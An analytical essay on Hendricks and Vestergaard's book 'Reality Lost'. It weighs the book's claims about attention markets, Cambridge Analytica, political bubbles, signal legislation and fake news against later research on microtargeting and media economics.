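# "Reality Lost" by Vincent F. Hendricks and Mads Vestergaard: attention markets, fake news and post-factual democracy

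## The book and its account of attention as a scarce resource

*Reality Lost: Markets of Attention, Misinformation and Manipulation* is a short open access book by Vincent F. Hendricks and Mads Vestergaard, two philosophers at the University of Copenhagen. Springer published it in September 2018, with a copyright date of 2019. They argue that news, rumours and political messages compete for a limited supply of human attention, and that this competition rewards whatever attracts attention, whether or not it is true. If this goes far enough, they argue, a democracy can become "post-factual", meaning that politically useful but misleading stories form the basis of debate and legislation.

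Hendricks, who edited the journal *Synthese* from 2005 to 2015, is a professor of formal philosophy, which applies logic and mathematics to philosophical problems. Vestergaard was a doctoral fellow when the book came out and had also worked on art projects and satire. Both belonged to the Center for Information and Bubble Studies (CIBS), which Hendricks directed. The centre opened in the autumn of 2015 with a five-year grant of 1.92 million euros from the Carlsberg Foundation, according to University Post's *New centre to study likes, retweets and upvotes*. Its founding idea came from finance, where a bubble forms when investors push an asset's price far above its worth. In the University of Copenhagen's *Center for Information and Bubble Studies is growing* (2015), Hendricks explained that people also "invest" opinions and likes, and political assets can overheat as financial ones do.

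The English book is based on a Danish one, *Fake News*, which Gyldendal published in 2017 with a subtitle meaning "when reality loses". Sara Høyrup translated it and Hendricks edited the English. The English version also covers the Facebook–Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 and cites press reports from that spring, although the preface is still dated July 2017.

Chapter 1 sets out the economics of attention, and Chapter 2 applies them to the news market. Chapter 3 covers political bubbles, which are political matters that get far more media attention than they merit. Chapter 4 classifies the types of misleading information, and Chapter 5 examines the psychology that makes people resist facts and turn to populism or conspiracy theories. Chapter 6 describes post-factual democracy and its opposite extreme, technocracy. The epilogue, Chapter 7, addresses a different danger, a society that knows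 too much about its citizens.

### How attention becomes a commodity

Information used to be hard to get. According to legend, the young Abraham Lincoln walked miles to borrow a book. In Chapter 1, Hendricks and Vestergaard contrast this with Project Gutenberg's 53,000 free books, which would take 145 years to read at one a day. Most of what is now available is free, but taking it in requires attention. They cite the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that information consumes its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

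The book's next premise is that attention is limited. A day has 24 hours, people who split their attention work more slowly and make more mistakes, and attention given to one thing is lost to everything else. Nor can people save it for later, since a waking person is always attending to something. Economists study how people and societies allocate scarce resources, so if attention is one, there can be an economics of it. "Reality Lost" uses "attention economy" to mean the study of an information-rich society in which attention has replaced information as the scarce resource.

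They add that the attention people have to give is spread more evenly than money. Some people concentrate better than others, but nobody has a thousand times as much attention to give as their neighbour. In *Fake News and Social Psychology*, a set of slides for the European Parliament, Hendricks says that the attention people receive follows "power laws", a pattern in which a few collect most of the total. Competition for attention is so fierce because a roughly equal supply is distributed very unequally among those who receive it.

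The last premise is that whoever holds attention can pass it on. A performer who points at someone in the audience makes everyone else look at that person, and a company that prints its name on a football shirt is buying some of the attention the player attracts. Since no one can persuade people who are not listening, anybody with a product or a candidate to promote has a reason to pay for attention, which therefore has a market price.

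Economists now accept much of this account of attention. In *The Economics of Attention*, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) define attention as the selective allocation of a mental resource that is scarce and rivalrous, meaning that one use crowds out another. They want economics to list it beside land, labour and capital. They also describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman in which people worked on two tasks at once and earned money only if they did the first one perfectly. Participants gave the first task the capacity it needed and the second whatever was left, much as a sensible person would divide a budget.

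But Loewenstein and Wojtowicz conclude in the same review that attention reflects a cascade of separate constraints rather than one fixed stock. In a 1957 experiment, listeners who heard a different passage of prose in each ear could follow only one of them, yet they had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. The limit was much more in the number of streams than in the amount of information. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz still think it reasonable to treat attention as one resource for many economic purposes, presumably including selling advertisements. However, an hour of close reading and an hour with the television on in the background are worth quite different sums to an advertiser, and counting hours misses this difference.

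### The New York Sun and the business of the attention merchant

The legal scholar Tim Wu uses the term "attention merchant" for a business that gathers an audience's attention and resells it to advertisers. Hendricks and Vestergaard follow Wu in tracing the model to Benjamin Day, who launched *The New York Sun* in 1833 at one cent when rival papers cost six. Day chose stories by how many copies they would sell, and sent for crime reports from the police and the courts daily. In 1835 the paper had great success with a series on the "scientific" discovery of bat people on the Moon, which included details of their promiscuous habits.

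One cent did not cover the cost of producing a copy, so more readers alone would have increased Day's losses. The business survived because its customers were advertisers, who were buying the readers. Suppose a copy costs *c* cents to produce, sells for *p* cents and brings in *a* cents from advertisers. Selling *n* copies then earns *n* × (*p* + *a* − *c*). With no advertisers, *a* is zero, the bracket is negative and every extra copy adds to the loss. Once advertisers pay enough to make the bracket positive, every extra reader adds to the profit.

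Truth is not a term in that sum. It can affect the result only through *n*, if readers who feel cheated stop buying the paper. Hendricks and Vestergaard conclude that truth is of little or no consequence to such a seller, which seems right about the seller's incentives, provided that readers do not punish falsehood much. But an indifferent seller will print a true story as readily as a false one if both draw the same crowd, so the model alone gives no reason to expect that lies will win. That expectation requires a further premise about what people like to look at.

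Commercial television repeated the scheme, using programmes to keep viewers watching until the next advertisement. According to the book, Google and Facebook adopted it too. Hendricks and Vestergaard quote the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who suggests asking who pays for Facebook. Advertisers do, so they are the customers and the users are the product.

### From attention to prediction

Unlike Day, online businesses record what users search for, buy and read, whom they write to and where they carry their phones, and this record is itself for sale. Hendricks and Vestergaard put the American data broker industry's 2012 revenue at 156 billion dollars, more than twice the budget of all the US intelligence services. They argue that data make it possible to predict things people have not disclosed, and that someone who can predict people can influence them.

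Their main example of the first step is the retailer Target, which tried to identify pregnant women from its customer data because new parents who buy nappies in a shop tend to buy everything else there too. About a year into the campaign, a father complained to a store that his 17-year-old daughter was getting pregnancy advertising. When the manager later rang him, the father apologised, because she was pregnant. The story is memorable but weak evidence, since we can't judge Target's accuracy from one correct guess without knowing how many were wrong. A shop that sends baby advertisements to enough young women will reach some pregnant ones by chance.

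The second step looks most troubling in what the mathematician Cathy O'Neil calls predatory advertising. Advertisers look for a person's "pain point" and target it, offering payday loans at extreme interest to people who cannot make ends meet and expensive courses to people stuck in dead-end jobs. Data brokers have sold lists of rape survivors, people with dementia, and people with gambling or drug addictions. A list of desperate people is useful to a swindler even if the sales pitch is crude, so the harm does not depend on any subtle power over minds.

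"Reality Lost" makes its largest claims about politics. It mentions Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, which sent over a billion targeted e-mails, and Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that advertised its ability to change audience behaviour with data. By the authors' account, both Leave.EU, a group campaigning for Brexit, and Donald Trump's campaign hired the firm, which from 2014 harvested data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their consent. They also cite reports of "voter disengagement", advertising that aimed to keep Black Americans from voting for Hillary Clinton. They write that the right data may make it possible to modify behaviour and "maybe even influence election results".

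### What Cambridge Analytica did, and whether targeting works

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated the Cambridge Analytica affair for three years and reviewed 700 terabytes of seized data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) confirmed much of the scandal. A personality quiz app by the Cambridge academic Aleksandr Kogan had about 300,000 users, but it also collected data on their Facebook friends, which is how Facebook arrived at its estimate of up to 87 million people. Kogan's company sold data to Cambridge Analytica's parent firm under a June 2014 contract, but that data eventually covered about 30 million people, all registered voters in the United States.

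This weakens the Brexit part of the story. Data on American voters could not have been useful in a British referendum, and the regulator found that Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries. Its work for Leave.EU was a limited analysis of membership data from UKIP, an anti-EU party. The regulator also found that the firm's supposedly secret methods relied mostly on free, widely used software. The models did fairly well on the people whose data had trained them and probably much worse on anyone else, and some staff doubted what their bosses were telling the public. The American part is less clear. The regulator suspected that some of the data was used for advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not establish which data went into which campaign.

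It remains unclear from this whether a more competent firm could have done it. "Microtargeting" can mean either tailoring, where the sender fits the wording to the reader, or delivery, where the sender chooses who sees a message.

Researchers have tested tailored messages many times since 2023 and found mostly small gains. Ben Tappin and colleagues found that targeting people on one attribute works as well as targeting them on several, MIT News reported. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages on four issues. Some participants read a message fitted to their own attributes, others read one fitted to the wrong attributes, and a third group read the best general message the model could write. The general message moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points, the fitted one by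 4.8 and the misfitted one by 3.1. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they warned against taking this as proof that personalisation cannot work, since they had tried only one model and one way of instructing it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale, in three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, and used conversations instead of single messages. Giving the AI personal information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change. Telling it to fill its case with facts and evidence, which required no personal data, added 2.29 points, about five times as much.

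The best evidence that microtargeting does work concerns matching advertisements to personality, which was Cambridge Analytica's selling point. Four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rate political advertisements as more persuasive when the style matches their personality. The researchers call the effects small but estimate that matching would win over an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, which could decide a close election. However, they count people as won over if they rate an advertisement above the midpoint of a scale for how persuasive it seems. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points out in a review of AI persuasion research that such ratings can differ from actual changes of mind. Telling people they are being targeted may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in *Warning people that they are being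 microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, and the matched advertisements remained more persuasive.

Two large studies of real elections tested delivery, and their results differ. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of about 37,000 randomly chosen Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements had gone to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. Small effects remain possible. A research brief from the Cato Institute gives an upper limit of 30 net votes per 1,000 dollars spent, compared with earlier estimates of about 6 for television, so the advertisements may have been worth buying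 even though hardly anyone changed their mind.

*Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout*, by Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), is the study that comes closest to Hendricks and Vestergaard's worry. More than 10,000 Americans installed an app that logged every advertisement they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and the researchers then checked state records to see who had voted. Some advertisers tried to talk people out of voting and used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find non-white users. In contested states, these users got four times as many such messages as their white neighbours, according to UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. The most common message presented boycotting the election as a form of protest, and people who saw the suppressive advertisements on Facebook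 were 1.9 percent less likely to vote, according to the university's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin.

Nobody assigned those advertisements at random, so part of the gap may come from advertisers choosing people who were already unlikely to vote. The result is still decent support for the book's passage on "voter disengagement". It also fits the rest of the evidence better than it might seem to, because keeping someone from voting is a different task from changing their opinion, and depends more on finding a suitable audience than on a psychological profile. The book's hedged sentence about election results holds up, but the idea that personal data give a campaign special influence over how voters think is much less well supported.

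### The epilogue on China and Silicon Valley

Chapter 7 of "Reality Lost" describes two routes to what it calls digital totalitarianism, the elimination of self-determination through data-driven control of behaviour. One starts with the state. In 2014 China's State Council announced a Social Credit System with the stated aim of making society more trustworthy. In the book's account, artificial intelligence will give every citizen and company a score based on bank records, shopping, social media and footage from hundreds of millions of cameras. Charity work raises the score and reckless driving lowers it. People with low scores can be refused a loan or a school place for their children, and about 9 million people had already been barred from booking flights or fast trains. Hendricks and Vestergaard compare the system to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates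 can never hide from the guards and therefore learn to behave.

This is a forecast from 2018. Hendricks and Vestergaard say that the system was still under construction and that participation would become compulsory only from 2020. They draw on a planning document, officials' ambitions, press reports on local trials and a running scheme called Sesame Credit, so the features they describe may never have all belonged to one system. Their remark that the system "seems to work" has an especially weak basis, because it relies on reports from the trial areas, where people living under the scheme had an obvious motive to praise it to journalists.

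The other road starts from the market, needs no dictator, and ends in "corporate totalitarianism", where nothing has any value except market value. "Surveillance capitalism" is Shoshana Zuboff's term for business that profits from predicting what people will do, and Google is Hendricks and Vestergaard's chief example. They cite a 2014 speech in which Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, presented the loss of privacy as something people accept in exchange for convenient, personalised services. They argue that prediction brings power as well as profit, because a company that knows what people will want can steer them at the right moment. They also quote the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who holds that Big Data essentially means the end of free will.

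The weak step in the book's argument is from prediction to control. Much of the support for it comes from people with something to sell. The book cites a slide by Cambridge Analytica's chief executive on how to pitch gun rights to fearful voters, and a French data broker who calls such methods "extremely powerful" in a *New York Times* article whose headline ends "Many Scoff". By the logic of Chapter 1, these claims are advertisements aimed at advertisers, and it matters little to the seller whether they are true.

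Credit scoring is a better example, though the chapter gives it less space. American data brokers can factor a person's online traces into a credit score, even how fast they scroll through a page, and Facebook has patented a way to rate people by their friends' average score. Lenders, landlords and employers then act on the number. None of this depends on persuading anyone, so the disappointing experiments on tailored messages don't weaken the example. Even an inaccurate score can keep someone from getting a mortgage.

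## Political bubbles: when a story gets more attention than it merits

Campaigns have to pay for advertisements, but news coverage costs them nothing, so in Chapter 2 Hendricks and Vestergaard examine how news organisations choose their stories. They call the rules behind those choices "media logic" and trace them to three influences, which newsrooms weigh differently. Journalistic ideals favour stories that are true and help citizens hold the powerful to account. Commercial interests favour whatever draws a large audience. Technology matters because each medium suits some material better than others; television, for example, suits pictures and short statements. After the first televised presidential debate, in 1960, a poll found that radio listeners thought Richard Nixon had won, while television viewers chose John F. Kennedy. Critics have objected that the sample was too small, but later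 experiments also found that television viewers give more weight to personality.

### Why networks that opposed Trump kept covering him

The book's main example of commercial interests winning is the 2016 US election. Most large newspapers endorsed Hillary Clinton. *The Arizona Republic* and *The San Diego Union-Tribune* backed a Democrat for the first time, and *USA Today*, which had never taken sides, urged its readers not to vote for Donald Trump. Even Fox News turned against him after he insulted one of its presenters, Megyn Kelly. Yet CBS mentioned Trump far more often than his rivals throughout the campaign. The network's chief executive, Leslie Moonves, said in February 2016 that the race "may not be good for America, but it's damn good for CBS", a remark he later called a joke.

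A network that ignored Trump would have lost viewers, and therefore advertising money, to one that didn't. Hendricks and Vestergaard add that the news agenda is a zero-sum game, because every minute of a broadcast spent on one candidate is lost to the others. Trump seems to have understood this early. At a meeting with Republicans in 2013, he reportedly promised to "suck all the oxygen out of the room". Airtime also affects what the public thinks about. Studies since the 1970s have found that audiences tend to regard the most prominent stories as the most important.

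We can't tell from a count of mentions how much of this coverage was excessive, though. Trump won the nomination of a major party, which is important news by any journalistic standard. To say that he got too much attention, we would need to know how much he should have got, and the same problem affects every example in Chapter 3.

### From tweet to television

Hendricks and Vestergaard argue that the internet has not spread attention more evenly, even though anyone can now publish, because online attention follows a power law and a few sites still get most of it. The number of sites with more than *x* visitors is proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is a positive constant. If α is 1, a tenth as many sites have over 10,000 visitors as have over 1,000, and a hundredth as many have over 100,000. The book also cites a comparison of six countries in which the online news agenda was more diverse where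 public service media were stronger, but six is a small sample and the countries differ in many other ways.

Social media also let politicians reach the public without answering questions. The Dutch politician Geert Wilders could respond to a media storm with a single tweet, which newspapers then quoted. Trump would tweet about something he had seen on television, and news channels would then report the tweet.

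There is now good evidence for part of this loop. Pograxha (2026), in the Trinity College Dublin doctoral thesis *Essays in Media Economics*, matched 705,695 tweets by 742 Italian members of parliament with official records of who spoke on daily news programmes and talk shows between 2018 and 2022. A tweet counted as viral if its likes, replies and shares put it in the top 1 percent. On an average day, a member had an 11.1 percent chance of speaking for at least a minute on some programme, which Pograxha treats as a sign of an invitation. The day after a member's first viral tweet, that chance rose by 23.7 percentage points. The effect had faded by the third day.

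A politician at the centre of a breaking story might go viral and get on television for the same reason, and the method cannot fully rule this out. But the increase came from private channels, which depend on advertising, while the public broadcaster showed no systematic response. If viral politicians were simply more newsworthy, both should have invited them. Pograxha also compared tweets by the same politician on the same day and found that extreme rhetoric, such as calling elections rigged or immigrants criminal, drew 39 to 54 percent more engagement. However, the television test included viral tweets of every tone, so it is only an inference that extremism leads to airtime.

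Politicians who notice these rewards have a reason to adapt. This process, in which institutions come to depend on the media and adjust to media logic, is called "mediatization." According to the book, politicians first adjust how they talk, and sometimes their legislation too.

### A definition borrowed from finance

Economists judge a financial bubble against the asset's fundamental value, which is what it would pay its owner in the long run. Hendricks and Vestergaard get their definition of a political bubble by substitution:

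| Financial bubble | Political bubble |
|---|---|
| Asset | News item |
| Price | Amount of attention |
| Fundamental value | Political substance |

A political bubble occurs when a political item gets far more media attention than its political substance justifies. "Political substance" is the item's capacity to represent a social problem, so that people can debate it and act on it.

Hendricks and Vestergaard also borrow a distinction from the economist John Maynard Keynes between investors, who try to predict what an asset will earn over its lifetime, and speculators, who try to predict the psychology of the market. By analogy, a politician invests by using the available evidence to estimate what a policy would do for society, including its side effects, and speculates by guessing what will attract attention. Provocation is often a good guess, because angrier opponents make the provocateur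 look more vigorous to supporters.

Reality Lost includes a good example of a political bubble. For years Trump promoted the claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States and so was not a legitimate president. Obama produced his birth certificate in 2011, which left no problem to solve, but the story continued. Trump conceded that Obama was born in the United States only in September 2016, and then blamed Clinton's 2008 campaign for starting the rumour.

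The analogy with finance is imperfect. Buyers in a financial bubble pay too much because they expect to resell for even more, so rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up again. Media companies do sell their audience's attention to advertisers, but nobody acquires attention to a burka ban to resell it later at a higher price. Keynes's point about psychology still applies. An editor who runs a story because every rival will run it is betting on market sentiment, much as a speculator does.

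The definition also does not require a bubble to burst. It compares the attention a story gets with the attention it merits at one time, and implies nothing about what happens next. A financial bubble ends with investors losing money, which gives them some reason to be careful, but a newspaper that has spent a month on a trivial row may have made a profit. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability*, also worry about viral news whose effects "far exceed the news' political substance". They compare public attention to a common pasture that its users can overgraze. A politician who starts a pointless quarrel keeps the publicity, while the harm falls on everyone whose business goes unreported. If that is right, we should not expect political bubbles to correct themselves.

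### Policy bubbles

Political scientists use a similar term, "policy bubble", with a different meaning. The article *Policy Bubbles* defines it as a real or perceived overreaction in policy that positive feedback reinforces over an extended period. For example, a government might keep spending more on a shrinking problem because the public demands it. A policy bubble involves excessive government action, whereas a political bubble involves excessive media coverage, so either could occur without the other. A row that fills the newspapers for a week could be a political bubble even if it changes no policy.

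Policy bubbles are easier to study in one respect, because budgets can be measured in money. But *How can governments respond to policy bubbles* acknowledges that some may be impossible to identify with reasonable confidence in their early phase. In *Policy Competition and Friction*, Baumgartner (2015) points out that a political imbalance can last indefinitely, unlike a financial bubble, which is inherently unstable. American airlines, for example, lobby much more effectively than their passengers do, and there is no reason to expect this to change. He also argues that whether the lack of gun control in the United States is a bubble depends on whether one sees it as a failure to regulate or a right to bear arms. Judgments about a story's political substance depend on one's views in the same way.

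### Signal legislation and two Danish laws

Hendricks and Vestergaard treat "signal legislation" as one of the main ways to speculate in attention. Such a bill is meant primarily to signal a point of view. Its sponsors have no real interest in its consequences, and often none in the size of the problem. Because the bill succeeds once the public has received the signal, it can move quickly, without expert commissions, and nothing that happens afterwards can count as failure.

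The book's first case is Denmark's ban on covering the face in public. The law's wording is general, but the foreign minister wrote on Facebook that it was aimed at the "dark men" who oppress women through the niqab and burka. The most recent Danish study, from 2009, had found only 100 to 200 women who wore these garments, about half of them converts to Islam. Forcing someone to cover her face was already punishable by up to four years in prison. France had introduced a similar ban in 2011, and the sociologist Agnès de Féo found that women who had worn the full veil before the ban now stayed at home, while those who wore it in public had started afterwards. Her findings don't show whether the total number rose or fell, but anyone who wanted to help these women would look at this kind of evidence. According to the book, Danish politicians showed no interest in it.

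The second case is the "jewelry law" of early 2016, which allowed the authorities to confiscate refugees' valuables. It made headlines around the world and caused outrage, but the authorities used the power only four times in its first year. The same package of laws made certain groups of refugees wait up to three years before they could apply to bring their families to Denmark, and this got little attention.

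The jewelry law is the better test of the definition, because both measures were in one package and applied to refugees. People who want to protect refugees and people who want fewer of them to come should be able to agree that a three-year separation matters more than four confiscations, so the comparison depends little on one's politics. It does rely on hindsight, because journalists in early 2016 could not know how rarely the authorities would use the power. The headlines may also have discouraged people from seeking asylum in Denmark, an effect that counting confiscations would miss. If the government wanted that effect, it was interested in consequences after all.

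### What one would have to measure

Neither case includes a figure for political substance. An invented example shows why such a figure is hard to produce. Suppose a country's media publish 500 stories about two bills. Bill A affects 200 people and gets 400 stories, and Bill B affects 4,000 people and gets 100. If substance is the number of people affected, Bill A merits 200/4,200 of the coverage, or about 24 stories. It got nearly 17 times that many, which looks like a bubble.

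But someone might reply that Bill A restricts a basic freedom, so each person it affects should count as 20. The two bills would then have equal substance and merit 250 stories each, so Bill A got 1.6 times the coverage it merited. If each person counts as 80, Bill A merits exactly the 400 stories it got, and there is no bubble. The result depends on the chosen weight, even though the numbers of people affected and stories published stay the same. A working measure would need such a weight, a rule for how coverage should rise with substance, and a threshold for "far more", and the book supplies none of these.

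Hendricks and Vestergaard see part of the difficulty. They accept that parties rank problems differently, and that the Danish left worries more about inequality and the right more about high taxes. They reply that there is still broad agreement that unemployment, immigration, crime and domestic violence are problems that need solving. This is true but does not help much. Two parties can both call immigration a problem when one thinks too many people come and the other thinks the country treats them badly. An editor also cannot work out from this agreement whether the veil deserves three stories or three hundred. Many supporters and opponents of the ban would say that it concerns the place of religion in public life, and that the number of wearers is irrelevant.

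Signal legislation is easier to test, because we can judge a bill by its sponsors' stated aims. If the aim is to free women from coercion, we can ask whether the sponsors found out how many women are coerced, why the existing penalty was not enough, and what happened in France. We can answer these questions without settling how much religious freedom is worth.

### Can a hopeless bill be useful?

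The book treats political signals as nearly worthless, since they mostly tell the public where a politician stands, which it usually knows already. Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron (2021) give a reason to disagree in *Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling*. They study "message bills", which legislators introduce knowing they will fail. In five successive Congresses, Rob Woodall, a congressman from Georgia, introduced a bill to abolish the federal income tax, and it never advanced.

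In their model, a voter wants a policy repealed but does not know how much her representative cares. He may be a "zealot", who minds the policy as much as she does, or a "slacker", who minds it less. Repeal is impossible now but may become possible after the next election, and then only a zealot will carry it out. Each doomed bill takes its sponsor an amount *k* of time and effort. Let *B* be the value, to someone who only wants to keep the office, of the better chance of re-election that the bills bring. Zealots then introduce *n* bills, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which *nk* is at least *B*. A slacker gains nothing by copying them, because the effort would at least cancel out the benefit. A zealot may still find the bills worthwhile, because he also wants to be in office when repeal becomes possible. The voter therefore learns from the bills how strongly her representative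 holds a position she already knew he had.

When Gibbs and colleagues applied this model to 1,007 bills in the US Congress, they estimated that most had no chance of passing. Legislators were more likely to introduce hopeless bills on subjects that mattered to their district's main industries, and those further from the political centre introduced more of them, as the model predicts. Contrary to the model, legislators did not introduce noticeably more when their party was likely to win control of the chamber soon. In an earlier paper, *Virtue Signaling*, Gibbs and Cameron (2020) also argue that if doomed bills take up time legislators would have spent preparing a workable replacement, voters get more committed representatives but worse laws.

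This is a valid objection to dismissing every political signal as empty, but it does little to defend the Danish laws. In the model, a signal is credible only because it requires a sacrifice from the sender. A parliamentary majority can pass a popular ban quickly, and unlike a message bill, the ban takes effect, with women in veils and refugees bearing most of the burden. Voters therefore learn much less from such a law about how hard its sponsors would work for them.

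### What representatives do when attention is elsewhere

Hendricks and Vestergaard advise readers to ask what is not getting attention while everybody watches the spectacle. In *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024) quantify one possible answer. They analysed about 217,000 votes in 666 roll calls in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018, comparing ordinary days with days when a deadly disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting pushed politics out of the news. For example, the House voted to repeal a tax on medical devices on 18 June 2015, the day after a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston.

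The researchers estimated which bills voters in each district would support from the industries and causes of residents who had donated to any political campaign. Donors are richer than most voters, but the estimates correlated strongly with opinion surveys and Californian ballot results. An extra 11,000 dollars or so from interest groups on the opposite side was associated with a rise in votes against the district's wishes of 8.3 percentage points on ordinary days and 20.8 points when a shock dominated the news.

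Interest groups may give to politicians who already agree with them, so the figure for ordinary days does not show that money changes votes. The difference of 12.5 points is stronger evidence, because the timing of hurricanes and shootings does not depend on which bill is up for a vote. Party leaders seem to have caused some of the pattern by moving contentious bills into these periods, but Balles and colleagues found an effect of similar size for votes that rescheduling probably did not affect.

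None of these shocks was a political bubble, and a row about burkas may not distract the public as a hurricane does. If it does, the study supports the book's claim that attention to one thing leads to neglect of others. This neglect does not depend on whether the dominant story is trivial. The Charleston shooting deserved its coverage, but the House was still voting on medical devices while few people were watching.

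## Fake news and resistance to facts

A political bubble can form around an entirely true story, but in Chapter 4 Hendricks and Vestergaard turn to information that misleads, beginning with the people who receive it. They distinguish people who are uninformed about a subject, and may have no belief about it at all, from people who are misinformed and take a false belief for a fact. Unlike the uninformed, misinformed people have to give up a belief as well as learn something new.

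Misinformation becomes disinformation when the sender intends to mislead. In 2003 the Bush administration argued for war by claiming that Saddam Hussein had working weapons of mass destruction. This was misinformation if the administration believed the claim, and disinformation if it knew the claim was false. The public heard the same claim either way, and in a 2015 poll 41 percent of Americans still believed that active weapons had been found in Iraq.

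The chapter then arranges information on a scale with three zones:

| Zone | Kind of information | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True statements | Verified facts |
| 2 | Doctored statements | Framing, exaggeration, omission or cherry-picking |
| 2 | Undocumented statements | Rumours, which may be true or false |
| 3 | False statements | Claims that contradict the facts |
| 3 | Lies | Intentionally false statements |
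| 3 | Bullshit | The speaker misrepresents their purpose |
| 3 | Fake news | The sender misrepresents their purpose by imitating journalism |

Reporting can fall into zone 2 even if every sentence in it is true. For example, about 9 percent of young Danes have a criminal conviction, and a newspaper that wrote only about them would give readers a badly distorted picture of Danish youth.

### Lies, bullshit and feigned news

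The last two rows draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. In his account, a liar misrepresents the facts and has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter misrepresents his purpose and doesn't care whether his words are true. A minister who answers an awkward question with a stream of accurate but irrelevant figures is bullshitting, because he wants to look helpful while he uses up the time. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a bigger threat to truth than lying, since the liar at least recognises a difference between true and false.

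Frankfurt also wrote that the bullshitter is "faking things", and Hendricks and Vestergaard build their definition of fake news on this. They call it "feigned news", meaning content made to look like journalism, and therefore like an attempt to find out the truth, but with another, hidden goal such as money or power. Much of it is false, but their definition does not require it to be.

Hendricks and Vestergaard accept that, under this definition, an undeclared advertisement is fake news even if every statement in it is true. The advertising executive David Ogilvy recommended making advertisements look like editorial pages because more people stop to read them. American broadcasters have shown companies' ready-made "video news releases" during newscasts without saying what they were. In 2014 *The New York Times* carried an article-like advertisement for the television series *Orange Is the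 New Black*, with accurate information about women in American prisons. Because it was labeled as an advertisement, it was not fake news in their sense, but the same text without the label would have been.

I think the definition gives the right result here, since readers expect a reporter to choose facts for their importance and an advertiser chooses them for other reasons. But the result is a problem for the scale, because "Reality Lost" says that misinformation gets worse from top to bottom. The unlabelled advertisement would then count as worse than an outright lie, even if its readers learned only true things about prisons. A single ranking can't cover all the rows, because the upper ones classify statements by their relation to the facts and the bottom two classify them by the sender's purpose.

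A reporter who makes an honest mistake spreads misinformation but not fake news. Accurate news can also mislead many people. *Defining Misinformation*, a chapter on the field's terminology, discusses a newspaper headline that went viral in 2021, reporting that a doctor had died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine and that the authorities were investigating. Both statements were true, but many readers probably concluded that the vaccine had killed him, which the medical examiner could neither confirm nor rule out.

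Satire can fool people without being fake news. In 2012 *The Onion*, an American satirical site, named the North Korean leader Kim Jong-Un the sexiest man alive. The online edition of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, apparently believed the story and republished it with 55 pages of photographs. *The Onion*'s writers imitate journalism but expect readers to get the joke, and the Chinese editors seem to have made an honest mistake.

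Benjamin Franklin's 1782 forgery is easier to classify. While negotiating peace in Paris, he printed a fake issue of a real Boston newspaper, with invented advertisements. It contained a letter reporting that Native Americans had scalped more than 700 people, including women and children, on British orders. Franklin hoped to turn British and European opinion against the war. He knew the story was false and disguised it as news, so it was both a lie and feigned news.

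Ordinary commercial news is the hardest case for the definition. Commercial broadcasters are attention merchants, and they don't remind viewers of this during the news. If a hidden commercial goal were enough to make news fake, much of American television news would be fake. The definition therefore needs a further condition, perhaps that concern for the truth never stops the sender from publishing a profitable story. *The New York Times* apologised in 2004 for misleading reports about Iraqi weapons, which someone who merely imitates journalism has little reason to do.

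### Four motives

Hendricks and Vestergaard list four reasons for making fake news: fun, web traffic, sales and power. James McDaniel did it for fun. In February 2017 he started a site of invented stories, including one that Michelle Obama had had a sex change, to show how gullible internet users are. The site got over a million views within a couple of weeks, and only a handful of the thousands of comments were critical. McDaniel then told his readers that it was all a joke. Unlike *The Onion*'s writers, he had hidden this until then.

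"Boris", a teenager from Veles in Macedonia, earned about 16,000 dollars from two pro-Trump sites between August and November 2016, in a country where the average wage was 371 dollars a month. He left school to do it full time. He wanted traffic because advertisers paid for clicks, and he did not care whether Trump won or whether readers believed him. This makes him a better example of Frankfurt's bullshitter than Franklin, whose plan depended on people believing the story.

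Undeclared advertisements are used to increase sales, and propaganda like Franklin's to gain or keep power. Propagandists may also want to confuse people rather than convince them of anything. Critics have accused Russia of circulating contradictory stories until nobody can tell what is true.

The motive for publishing fake news affects which remedies could work. If advertising networks had refused to pay Boris, he would have had no reason to continue, but a government that wants to influence a foreign election can fund a website without advertising revenue.

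### Can anyone know the intent?

We know why Boris published his stories because he told a journalist, but most people who publish propaganda won't reveal their motives. During the German election campaign of 2017, a photograph circulated of Angela Merkel with young women in white, with a caption implying that she was congratulating Muslim child brides. The women were refugees in a Turkish camp who had dressed up to welcome her. Investigators traced some of that period's stories about refugees to Russian trolls, while others started in Germany. Readers could not tell from the content which were which. Hendricks and Vestergaard admit that intent is hard to prove, but they need it to separate misinformation from disinformation and journalism from fake news.

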